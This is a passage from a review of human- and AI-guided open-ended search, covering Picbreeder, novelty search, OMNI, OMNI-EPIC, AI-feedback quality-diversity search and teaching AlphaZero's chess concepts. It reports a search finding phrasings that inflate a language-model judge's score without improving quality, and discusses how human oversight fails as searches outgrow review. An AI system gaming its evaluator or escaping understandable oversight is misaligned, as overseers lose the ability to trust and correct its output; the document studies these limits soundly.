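The best-known experiment is Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007. As Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) describe in *Picbreeder*, the user sees 15 images, selects between one and 14 of them, and receives 15 new ones bred from the selection. Users can publish results they like, and anyone else can branch a published image, which means continuing its evolution from that point. The original stays on the site, so several people can evolve it in different directions.

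A small neural network draws each image by calculating the colour of every point:

$$(\text{hue}, \text{saturation}, \text{brightness}) = F(x, y, d)$$

where $x$ and $y$ give the position of the point and $d$ is its distance from the centre. The network combines simple functions such as sine waves, which produce repetition, and bell curves, which produce symmetry. Evolution starts with very small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. Gifbreeder, a recent site described in *Limbomorphs* (2026), adds time as an input so that people can breed short animations.

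Secretan and colleagues also evolved networks for similar numbers of generations using random selections. The resulting images had some structure but resembled nothing familiar. Picbreeder's users produced recognisable faces, animals and landscapes, so their choices affected where the search went.

People usually tire after 10 to 20 generations, so branching divides the work among users. Secretan and colleagues found that the median published image took 11 generations in its own session, but 135 when they included its ancestors. An earlier site, the Living Image Project, instead asked visitors to vote on a single shared population. It collected 8,346 votes in 14 months but completed only 25 generations, and users had no way to coordinate conflicting votes.

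Picbreeder doesn't need to settle such conflicts, because an image's lineage can continue if just one person finds it interesting, and nobody who objects can stop it. That works well for art, but in a search that could produce something dangerous, one careless user could continue a lineage that everyone else had rejected. Giving the community a veto would also have a drawback, because most of the site's top-rated images did not have top-rated parents. Deleting unpopular images would have prevented many of the best ones from being created.

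### Setting the same images as goals

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether an automated search could find Picbreeder's images again if it had them as goals. They used the same algorithm and the same kind of network, but replaced the user with a score for similarity to a target image. The score compares the brightness of each pixel, and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, with the same values in the target. For a candidate value $c$ and a target value $t$, the difference is

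$$d(c,t) = 1 - e^{-5|c-t|}$$

If $\bar d$ is the average of these differences, the image scores $1 - \bar d^{\,2}$. An exact copy scores 1, and Woolley and Stanley counted anything above 0.75 as a success. They made 20 attempts at each of six targets, with 150 images per generation and up to 30,000 generations.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful attempts out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
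|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Picbreeder's users saw about 1,100 images on the way to the Skull, while each failed attempt to find it again tested about 4.5 million. The Skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A search that rewards resemblance to a skull discards such images, just as directed search in the maze discarded robots that backed out of a dead end. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of similarity would make this worse, because it would penalise the necessary ancestors more heavily. Their score did work when the path was easy. After they supplied the right network structure for the Simple target, so that evolution only had to tune the connections, 19 of 20 attempts succeeded.

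The experiment does not show that people are better at reaching a chosen goal, because Woolley and Stanley picked the six targets after Picbreeder's users had found them. No one had to find a skull, and any other interesting image would have counted as a success for the site. Woolley and Stanley write that evolving the Skull from scratch would be virtually impossible even for a person, and that users who arrive with a particular image in mind often find Picbreeder frustrating.

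Other automated methods have also done better at finding Picbreeder's images. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) note that quality-diversity search helps, and that gradient descent works well if the network's structure is fixed beforehand, citing *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) for the second result. The failure therefore seems to come from combining evolution with a similarity score, and it doesn't show that goals are useless in general. The more important lesson for a designer is probably that human selection can keep a search producing things people like without giving anyone much control over what those things are.

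### Sharing the work with novelty search

People can delegate part of the exploration to a program and focus on the important choices. Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, tried this on the robot mazes from Lehman and Stanley's novelty search experiment. The user sees a panel showing each robot's path through the maze. They select the promising robots and press one of three buttons. "Step" breeds one new generation. "Novelty" runs a short novelty search from the selected robots and returns the most unusual results. "Optimize" runs a directed search towards the goal, which is useful once a robot has almost reached it.

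Six people who knew evolutionary algorithms each solved both mazes five times. Five people solved each maze six times without the Novelty button. The averages were:

| Method | Medium maze: human choices | Medium maze: robots tested | Hard maze: human choices | Hard maze: robots tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with Novelty button | 30.1 | 6,729 | 32.0 | 7,481 |
| People without it | 148.8 | 12,741 | 1,179.5 | 24,447 |
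| Novelty search alone | none | 22,116 | none | 33,320 |

The users could see the whole maze, but the robots could not. To check whether this explained the advantage, Woolley and Stanley ran a directed search that rewarded robots for following the correct route. It still needed 22,594 tests on the medium maze and 26,954 on the hard one. Users may also have noticed signs that a score would not measure, such as a robot looping back before continuing in the right direction.

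The reduction in human choices is less certain than the averages suggest. The average of 1,179.5 choices on the hard maze has a standard deviation of 1,838, so a few very long runs probably account for much of it. The Step button also made larger random changes for people who didn't have the Novelty button, which may have caused some of their extra work.

Fewer choices also mean less supervision. On the hard maze, people with the Novelty button made one choice for every 234 robots tested, compared with one for every 21 without it. Most of those robots never appeared on the screen. This is harmless in a simulated maze, but if testing a candidate could cause damage, the damage might happen between human choices.

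### Learning which differences matter to people

A program can learn from a sample of people's answers instead of asking them to make every choice. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to choose the dimensions of a MAP-Elites grid. A designer can easily think of height and weight as dimensions for robots, but would find it harder to list the ways pictures of a bear might differ.

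The method shows a person three artifacts and asks whether the second or the third is more similar to the first. A fixed program first turns each artifact $x$ into a list of features $f(x)$. The part that learns then compresses this list into a few numbers, $z = W f(x)$, which serve as the artifact's coordinates on a map. If the person answers that the second artifact is more similar, training adjusts $W$ to reduce the loss

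$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1,z_2) - D(z_1,z_3)\big)$$

where $D$ is distance on the map and $m$ is a margin chosen in advance. The loss is zero once the second artifact is closer to the first than the third is, by at least the margin.

Suppose the margin is 1 and three pictures of bears start at $z_1 = (1,1)$, $z_2 = (1,4)$ and $z_3 = (3,1)$. The person says the first picture is more similar to the second than to the third, but the map places the second 3 units from the first and the third only 2 units away. The loss is $1 + 3 - 2 = 2$. If training moves the second picture to $(1, 2.5)$ and the third to $(4,1)$, the distances become 1.5 and 3. The expression inside the brackets is now $-0.5$, so the loss is zero. Since $W$ also places every other picture, one answer can shift the whole map, and training has to find a compromise between thousands of answers. MAP-Elites then uses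 the map as its grid.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with ten joints, a robot in a maze and a program that generates images from text. For the arm and the maze, no person answered any questions. A formula that knew where the arm or robot ended up supplied 1,000 answers for the arm and 200 for the maze. This let them compare the learned map with a grid based on the true positions. The scores below, out of 100, add up the quality of the best solution in each cell of that true grid:

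| How the search measured diversity | Arm: everything found | Arm: final archive | Maze: everything found | Maze: final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers collected throughout the search | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Answers collected only at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| No answers (best of four versions) | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| True positions | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

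The search that kept collecting answers did almost as well as one that used the true positions when everything it found was counted. Its final archives were much worse, presumably because the learned map put solutions that really differed into the same cell, which could keep only one. In the maze, the answers hardly improved the archive.

For images, Ding and colleagues used 10,000 answers from DreamSim, a model trained on about 20,000 image triplets that people had judged. With the prompt "an image of a bear in a national park", the resulting map arranged the pictures partly by the size of the bear and the type of landscape. People then compared the results with those of the usual method, which generates many images and keeps the ones that best match the prompt. They preferred the new method's images in 58.4% of comparisons and the usual method's in 31.9%, and they found the new set more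 diverse in 66.7%. Their judgments are better evidence of diversity than the automatic score, because DreamSim produced that score and had also supplied the answers.

*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) takes a similar approach, also with MAP-Elites. It reports that the measure of behaviour learned from human feedback matched human requirements much better than measures learned from the data alone.

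### Scoring groups and comparing attempts

A user can also guide a search by scoring whole groups of artifacts. In *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020) apply this to Lenia, a cellular automaton in which some patterns look like small creatures and others like stripes or spots. They first found that a search can produce great diversity by one measure and very little by another, so a single measure may miss what a particular user cares about.

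Their system therefore sorts patterns into groups as it discovers them, and splits a group in two when it can no longer describe the group's patterns any better. After each split, the search pauses. The user looks at a few images from each group and gives the group a score for interest. The search then picks a group to explore with a probability that rises with its score. Under the standard softmax rule, group $i$ with score $s_i$ has probability

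$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Three groups with scores of 3, 1 and 0 would get 84%, 11% and 4% of the experiments. Etcheverry and colleagues report that very little feedback was enough to direct the search towards either creature-like or striped patterns, but all of that feedback came from simulated users.

This rule can't be relied on to exclude anything dangerous. If these scores applied throughout the 4,000 experiments that followed each run's initial random phase, the search would still explore the least interesting group about 170 times. The program also forms the groups without the user's input, so if it puts harmful and harmless patterns in the same group, no score can separate them.

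Reinforcement learning usually learns preferences from a different question, namely which of two attempts is better. A common model assigns each attempt $a$ a reward $r(a)$ and assumes that people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Training adjusts the rewards to fit the answers. If $a$ has 2 more points than $b$, the model predicts that people will prefer $a$ 88% of the time. An agent can then learn varied skills by maximising this reward together with a reward for diversity. Hussonnois and colleagues used this combination for their agent in the room with four hazards.

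The choice of question matters for safety. People can penalise harm when asked which attempt is better, but not when asked only which of two pictures is more similar to a third, because they cannot object that all three are unacceptable. Ding and colleagues' map can learn that dangerous artifacts differ from safe ones, but MAP-Elites would then keep the best examples of both. To exclude the dangerous ones, a designer must penalise them in the score or filter them out.

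### Where human guidance fails

People can judge only a small part of what a search produces. The arm experiment generated 100,000 candidates and used 1,000 answers about three candidates each, so a real person giving those answers would have seen at most 3% of the candidates. In the maze, it would have been at most 0.3%. That person would almost certainly never see a rare dangerous artifact. Asking more questions helps, and Ding and colleagues found that the score on the arm task rose with the number of answers. But they paid only one cent per evaluation in the image study, and reviewing software costs far more. If an expert needed half an hour per program, 1,000 questions about three programs each would take 1,500 hours. Designers can train a model to answer instead, but then the search depends on the model's judgement.

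People may miss important differences even between artifacts they do see. When Woolley and Stanley's automated search successfully copied the Crescent, the images looked right, but their networks averaged about 20 functions and 26 connections, compared with seven of each in the original. A Picbreeder user who saw only the images could easily miss this. Similarly, two programs might display the same result while one also copies the user's passwords. Etcheverry and colleagues' system uses only the last frame of each pattern, so a pattern that moves can look the same as one that stays still. Picbreeder later added a viewer that shows what each part of a network contributes to an image. This helps with small networks but would be much harder to use on a large program.

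Preferences also differ between people and can change during a search. Earle and colleagues mention one prolific Picbreeder user who kept to simple shapes and straight lines, while others favoured insects or faces. Woolley and Stanley expect a user's criteria to shift as new things appear, and they see this as an advantage because the user can follow up an unexpected discovery. But if a system learns a user's preference from their answers, these shifts can make old answers wrong. Ding and colleagues' method keeps training on earlier answers along with new ones, so someone who changes their mind has to give enough new answers to outweigh the old ones. It also updates the map for the last time halfway through the run, so any change of mind after that has no effect.

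A preference learned from early artifacts may not apply to later ones. In the arm experiment, both versions that used answers had the same number, but the one that collected them all at the start, about randomly generated solutions, scored 54.5, while the other scored 72.5. New answers can correct the map only for differences that the features record. If the features describe only a robot arm's joint angles, the map can't reflect that a movement crushes whatever the arm is holding, however many answers are collected.

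Of the studies described here, only the one by Hussonnois and colleagues measured harm, and it used a formula in place of people. The studies in which real people made the choices measured speed, variety or taste. The closest they came to safety evidence was in Woolley and Stanley's mazes, where far fewer robots ended in dead ends in typical runs guided by people than under novelty search, and fewer than when the score rewarded the correct route. However, the users could see the dead ends on the screen and already knew to avoid them.

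## Steering the search with a model of human interest

A language model can judge every candidate in a long search, which a person cannot do. Researchers call a model used this way a model of interestingness. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing has learned much of their taste. Hand-written formulas for interest tend to fail once a search optimises them, as the novelty score did when robots could wander out of the maze.

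### How OMNI chooses tasks

OMNI selects tasks for an agent to practise. It favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, then uses a language model to screen out the trivial ones. Without the language model, an agent could spend forever learning to rearrange silverware, because each arrangement is slightly new and quite learnable.

To measure change, OMNI regularly tests the agent on every task and adjusts the success rate for what random actions would achieve. It keeps two running averages of the result. One of them, $p_{\text{recent}}$, follows new results fairly closely, and the other, $p_{\text{gradual}}$, lags behind. Learning progress is the gap between them:

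$$LP = |f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})|, \qquad f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{p + 0.1(1-2p)}$$

The function $f$ gives more weight to changes at low success rates. Learning progress is 0.18 when the averages are 10% and 5%, but only 0.007 when they are 90% and 85%. Any task with a steady success rate scores zero, even one at 50%, which would score highest under the $p(1-p)$ rule. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a task that the agent is forgetting also scores well.

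The language model then sorts the tasks:

1. Take the unsorted task that the agent does best and label it interesting.
2. Ask the language model which of the remaining tasks are boring for an agent that can already do the interesting ones.
3. Repeat until every task has a label.
4. Multiply each boring task's weight in the selection by 0.001.

For example, if the agent is best at collecting wood, the model labels "collect 2 wood" and its variants as boring, and the next interesting task might be placing a table.

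### Results in three environments

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter (a two-dimensional version of Minecraft), BabyAI (a grid of rooms where the agent follows written instructions) and AI2-THOR (a realistic simulated kitchen). The Crafter task list had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones that repeated them with larger quantities, and 1,023 placeholders that the agent always failed. The kitchen had no task list, so GPT-4 proposed new tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them.

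The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned at a 20% success rate in Crafter and BabyAI, and at 60% in the kitchen.

| Environment | Random choice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks (15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI (1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen (unlimited) | 0 | 2 | 13 |

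In Crafter, OMNI's agent even learned more of the boring tasks, which it hardly practised. The kitchen result is harder to interpret because the learning-progress baseline drew on randomly generated tasks of up to ten stages, while GPT-4 was prompted to suggest tasks that were learnable as well as interesting. OMNI's advantage there may come mostly from easier tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with a hand-written rule that labelled tasks as they would. In the main Crafter and BabyAI experiments, OMNI did about as well with the language model as with this rule. But the Crafter prompt included worked examples in which "collect 2 wood" was uninteresting to an agent that could collect wood, so the researchers had already shown GPT-3 the pattern it was supposed to recognise. The comparison is also weak evidence that the model agrees with people in general, because the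 researchers wrote both the rule and the examples.

In one variant, Zhang and colleagues added synonyms to the task list, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", and GPT-3 mistakenly labelled them boring. The label would be right for a person, but this agent received each phrase as an unrelated code and had to learn it separately. The agent learned 307 tasks with OMNI, barely more than the 302 with learning progress alone, and 389 with an ideal judge. When the researchers explained the agent's limitation in GPT-3's prompt, the number rose from 307 to 393. They could find the fault because they had an ideal judge for comparison, which a search with unfamiliar tasks would not have.

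### Tasks written as code

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, widened the range of possible tasks by having a language model write each one as a program. The system works in a cycle:

1. Pick a random task from an archive of solved and failed tasks, and retrieve the tasks most similar to it.
2. Have a language model read these and describe a new task that should be both interesting and learnable.
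3. Have a language model write the simulated world, the reward and a separate test of success. If the code does not run, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it.
4. Have a language model compare the new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and discard it if it is not interestingly new.
5. Train a robot on the task, starting from what a robot learned on the most similar solved task.
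6. Run the success test. If the robot has failed, revise the task or its reward and try again, up to a limit, then store the task as solved or failed.

Step 4 is necessary because the model in step 2 sees only a few archived tasks and might repeat one it hasn't seen. In the training run that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail, robots solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and step 4 discarded only one. Either the task generator was already good or the check was lenient, and we cannot tell which from these counts.

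Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one version that had no archive and another that never asked for interesting tasks. In three runs of each version, the full system produced more varied tasks, with a reported p-value below 0.05. An exact version of their test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with so few runs, even if every run of one system beats every run of the other, so the result is weaker than it sounds. In five further runs with real training, the full system also created more tasks that were interesting, suitably difficult and eventually solved. But a language model judged which tasks were interesting, which favours a system whose tasks another language model has already filtered for interest.

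In a study of the success test, fifty people's judgements matched the test's results 72.7% of the time. This figure measures agreement on whether the robot had done the task, not on whether the task was interesting. People disagreed with the test in more than a quarter of judgements, which matters because the archive guides all later tasks.

In one task, the success test in the code does not match the task description. The robot is supposed to clear a construction site by putting bricks, metal and wood into the correct bins while avoiding moving vehicles. In the code, the bins are solid boxes, and a brick counts as delivered once it has touched the robot and then the right box. The test does not check whether the robot hits a vehicle. The task came from a long run in which Faldor and colleagues trained no robots and assumed that every task was solvable, so nothing in the run would have revealed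 the problem.

### AI feedback in quality-diversity search

A language model can also score finished artifacts. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used one to evaluate texts in MAP-Elites, producing short opinion pieces and stories. One model writes a new text based on examples from the grid. Another judges whether the text is good and on topic, and its probability of answering "yes" rather than "no" determines the quality score. The answer to a similar question, such as whether a story is romance or horror, determines the text's cell.

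This search found a better and more varied collection than every simpler method, according to the model's own scores. The advantage was much smaller in human ratings. Six people, all authors or their colleagues, rated texts without knowing which method had produced them. The search scored 0.772 on a combined measure of quality and variety, while a model given the same three examples every time scored 0.767. The raters gave this simpler method's texts a higher average quality score, 4.1 out of 5 against 3.9.

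The raters also sorted the texts into categories such as romance, horror or neither. The language model agreed with a given rater 73% of the time, as often as two raters agreed with each other. When both raters chose the same category, the model agreed with them 82% of the time, or 95% if that category was not the neutral one. So the model seems about as reliable as another person at sorting texts into categories, at least when they are this easy to tell apart.

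The model was less reliable at judging quality. Human ratings generally rose with its scores, but the relationship disappeared for scores between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrasings that raised the score without improving the text. MAP-Elites keeps the highest-scoring text in each cell, so over time it favors texts in this top range, where the scores are least informative about quality. Bradley and colleagues suggest scoring with several different models, which helps only if the models don't all make the same mistakes.

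OMNI put less optimization pressure on the language model that judged which tasks were interesting. In Crafter and BabyAI, the model only labelled tasks on a fixed list, and nothing in the system rewrote the tasks to get better labels. Zhang and colleagues expect that training a task generator to get better labels would eventually make the labels a poor sign of interest.

### Searching for artificial life

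In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to simulated worlds. They judge the worlds with a vision-language model, which has learned to match pictures with descriptions and converts each picture into a list of numbers. The search can look for a world that matches a written description, a varied collection of worlds, or a single world that keeps changing. To find a world that keeps changing, it compares each frame with all earlier frames from the same world and selects worlds whose later frames don't resemble any earlier ones.

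*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* scored all 262,144 cellular automata in the family that includes Conway's Game of Life, which is famous for producing complex patterns from simple rules. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%. This is encouraging but a fairly loose check, since about 13,000 automata are in the top 5%. The score also measures only visual novelty.

### Using the judge to avoid dangerous tasks

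In an appendix to *OMNI*, Zhang and colleagues propose that the judge could also make a search safer. Developers would make it less likely to select dangerous tasks by updating it with feedback from another AI system or from people, much as they train chatbots on human comparisons. Zhang and colleagues report no test of this proposal and call for further research on how well it would work.

OMNI-EPIC, which shares two authors with OMNI, also does not test the proposal. In 2026, Sheth and colleagues still warned that models of interestingness may be misaligned with human values. They suggest that language models could estimate both novelty and risk, but they report no experiment either. The proposal therefore probably remained untested in October 2026, although the lack of a reported experiment is only indirect evidence. Hussonnois and colleagues' experiment with hazardous areas may be the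 closest measurement, but it did not use a language model to choose tasks.

Researchers could run a basic test with few resources. They could add known dangerous tasks to the Crafter list, update the judge, and count how often the agent practised those tasks before and after the update. They should also count how many harmless tasks the agent no longer learned.

OMNI's selection rule would need changes before it could keep an agent away from dangerous tasks. Suppose the language model labels one dangerous task boring and 15 harmless tasks interesting, and all have the same learning progress. The dangerous task then accounts for about one attempt in 15,000. A Crafter run lasts 100 million steps and an attempt lasts at most 1,500, so the agent would still try the dangerous task at least four times on average. Setting the multiplier for boring tasks to zero would fix this. But the sorting procedure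 also labels the agent's best task interesting without consulting the language model, so a dangerous task that the agent does well could bypass the model's judgment. Every task therefore needs a separate safety check before the agent attempts it.

### Where the judge goes wrong

Even a perfect model of human interest would not be a safety filter, because people find many dangerous things interesting. Under OMNI's kitchen prompt, suggested tasks should be novel, diverse and worth learning. The prompt does not mention harm, and it includes a window in its list of objects and "broken" in its list of states an object can be in. Breaking the window would be a sensible suggestion under those instructions for an agent that has only picked things up.

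The judge also depends on what people have written. It may favour familiar tasks, because a model can rate an original task as pointless when its training data contained nothing similar. Nobody has shown that a language model would have kept the unpromising ancestors of Picbreeder's Skull. Faldor and colleagues searched online and found no copies of their environments, but they cannot rule out that the training data contained similar ones. They hypothesise that a growing archive of discoveries would help the judge generalise beyond human data, but leave this to future research.

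A judge also evaluates only the qualities that its instructions mention. When Bradley and colleagues asked for variety in whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. A human reader would have noticed, but none of the judge's questions covered the interaction.

Updating the judge with human feedback could correct some of these faults, but people's tastes may shift towards whatever the search shows them, which Sheth and colleagues describe as a feedback loop. Feedback from people who have seen only the judge's selections might then confirm its biases.

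Replacing the underlying model can change the direction of the search even if the prompt stays the same. In a poetry experiment, Bradley and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write the poems and to judge them. With an older version, evolving poems towards randomly chosen genres and tones scored higher than requesting such poems directly, but with a newer version the two methods scored about the same. Since GPT-4 did both jobs, the experiment cannot separate a change in judgement from a change in writing. Developers could separate them by having the old and new models judge the same stored artifacts before switching. They would also need to decide whether to rejudge the archive, which would otherwise mix artifacts selected under two standards.

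## Whether people can understand what the search produces

A language model that judges a search is also an observer, and the search can stay open-ended for the model even when no person can follow it any more. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design new but could never learn the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering is also surprised by the designs but learns from each one, so the system is open-ended for the student. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft understands every design and finds nothing new. People could end up in the mouse's position while a superhuman AI with a larger memory still judges its own output open-ended, so Hughes and colleagues put human observers first when safety is at stake.

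The claim that a system stops being open-ended for people who cannot understand it holds only if those people stop learning anything from it. Any improvement in their predictions, even a small one, satisfies the learnability condition. Someone might read a thousand evolved programs and learn only that each tends to be a little longer than the last. If predictions of length count toward that person's loss, the condition can hold even though they have no idea what the programs do. A system can therefore remain open-ended for people long after they lose the ability to supervise it.

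### How knowledge moves between people and AI

Hughes and colleagues treat people and AI as one joint system in which knowledge builds up and passes back and forth. They attach risks to each route and suggest where safety methods could go:

| Route | Risk | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI builds on AI knowledge | Discoveries with dangerous uses, and agents that pursue the wrong goal | Safe exploration and limits on side effects |
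| People learn what AI has discovered | Artifacts too complex for informed oversight | Automated interpretability, or systems designed to teach |
| AI learns from people, who guide it | No clear objective to correct, and unpredictable output | Human feedback, and alerts about unexpected artifacts |
| People build on one another's knowledge | Institutions unprepared for new capabilities, and feedback loops like those behind stock-market flash crashes | Rapid changes in governance, before harmful artifacts become entrenched |
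| The process as a whole creates knowledge | Parts that are safe separately but interact badly | Monitoring and fast, coordinated responses |

The third route depends on the second, since people who don't understand an artifact can't give useful feedback on it. Hughes and colleagues call solutions to these problems "minimum specifications" for any open-ended system worth building. But they ask only that people "at least partially understand the significance" of new artifacts. A developer would still have to decide how much understanding is enough and whether it matters if only a few specialists have it.

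### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that its neural network had still learned to represent many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

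They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. A layer of the network turns every position into a long list of numbers, its activations. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector $v$ that scores the chosen line at least as high as a worse one at every step:

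$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

$z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line and the worse line. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of the entries in $v$, sets most of them to zero, so the concept depends on few activations. A working version also needs something like a minimum gap between the two scores, or a vector of zeros would pass. For example, if the activations are $(0.9, 0.4, 0.2)$ in the chosen line and $(0.3, 0.4, 0.6)$ in the worse one, the vector $(1, 0, 0)$ gives scores of 0.9 and 0.3, so the first activation alone separates the two lines. If the plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

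This produced many candidates, including concepts that people already knew and some that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

1. **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
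2. **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the better reconstruction, whatever number they used. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

About 1.7% of the candidates survived both filters. Schut and colleagues attribute the teachability filter's 97.6% rejection rate to their choice of a student that did not already know the concept. The rejected candidates may still be teachable, so the rate is weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

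The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
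|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better because the pawn has advanced; otherwise it would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of the four new ones afterwards.

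Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Eight rises and two falls, all in whole puzzles, produced a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the ordinary standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. If the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would still occur about 11% of the time.

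The experiment also had no human control group. Schut and colleagues compared the student network's results with those of a student trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions between the two tests. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but doubt that such experienced players are easy to influence in this way. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

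Even if the gain is real, people could match AlphaZero's moves without understanding them. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. All 13 concepts had passed the test with an AI student, yet five of them brought no improvement in a grandmaster. With so few puzzles, this could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that people can learn whatever another AI can.

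Chess is probably a favourable case. It has clear rules and a long history of human study, and the pupils were among the best players in the world. Hughes and colleagues think people can learn from AlphaGo's play largely because people invented Go. The chess researchers could also choose which concepts to teach, but someone who supervises a search has to deal with whatever it produces, including the artifacts no one can explain.

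### Following a lineage

When an agent rewrites its own code, reviewers can at least read each change. Srikanth and colleagues report that in the longest AIDE² run, the system kept seven of 99 proposed rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Each rewrite it kept was the starting point for the next, so a reader can see how the last agent differs from the first by reading seven edits in order. A useful record would store each edit with the model's stated reason and the test results before and after.

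The chain of ancestors omits part of the history, because the program that writes AIDE²'s rewrites also reads earlier agents that were never kept, along with their grades. It could put an idea from one of them into a later agent, and the seven edits would not show where the idea came from. The same problem arises in any search that puts examples from outside the lineage into the prompt. To trace an idea or a fault to its source, reviewers need a record of everything the model read before it wrote each edit.

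Reviewers also need to know why an edit helped, and the model's stated reason may be wrong. One test is to remove the edit from the final agent and grade the agent again. Testing all seven edits this way would take seven more gradings, which is few compared with a run of 100 agents. But a later edit may not work without an earlier one, and seven edits form 21 pairs that might interact. Some of the changes in AIDE² compress the agent's memory while it works, so to explain one of its decisions, a reviewer would need both the full log and the compressed notes the agent had at the time.

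### Explaining newly invented designs

Code is less informative when the search produces neural networks, because most of what a network does depends on numbers it learned in training. Interpretability researchers try to explain those numbers, but their methods are often built around one kind of system. Schut and colleagues, for example, relied on the lines of play that AlphaZero considers, earlier versions saved during its training and a collection of human games. They also had to choose which layers to examine, and picked two where AlphaZero's games produced a wider range of activation patterns than human games did.

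A new network design produced by a search may have no comparable layers, and its task may have no human examples. Hughes and colleagues expect that applying current methods to each new domain would take formidable effort. They hope that automated interpretability, in which AI models write the explanations, can improve as the artifacts become more complex. But they acknowledge that this is a demanding goal, since a tool that could keep up with an open-ended system indefinitely would have to be able to explain anything.

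Their alternative is to build systems that are easier to understand in the first place, or whose purpose includes teaching people. Training a system to do this requires a score for legibility. Asking readers how clear an explanation seems would reward explanations that are merely persuasive. A better score would measure how much the explanation helps them predict new cases:

$$\text{legibility} = \text{accuracy after the explanation} - \text{accuracy before}$$

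By this measure, AlphaZero's solutions improved the grandmasters' scores by 22 percentage points, if we ignore the effects of practice and differences between the puzzles. The measure works only for behaviour that appears in the new cases. If a program deletes files once a year and no test case covers that day, readers can predict every test result correctly and still miss the danger.

People cannot take such a test for every artifact in a long search. A developer could test a weaker language model instead, but then the search would favour output the model can understand. Testing people on a random sample of artifacts would show whether the model's results still agree with theirs.

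### A proof can be checked without being understood

For some purposes, people can rely on an artifact they do not understand. If a mathematical proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check that every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. Anyone who trusts the checker can use the theorem, even if nobody can explain why it is true.

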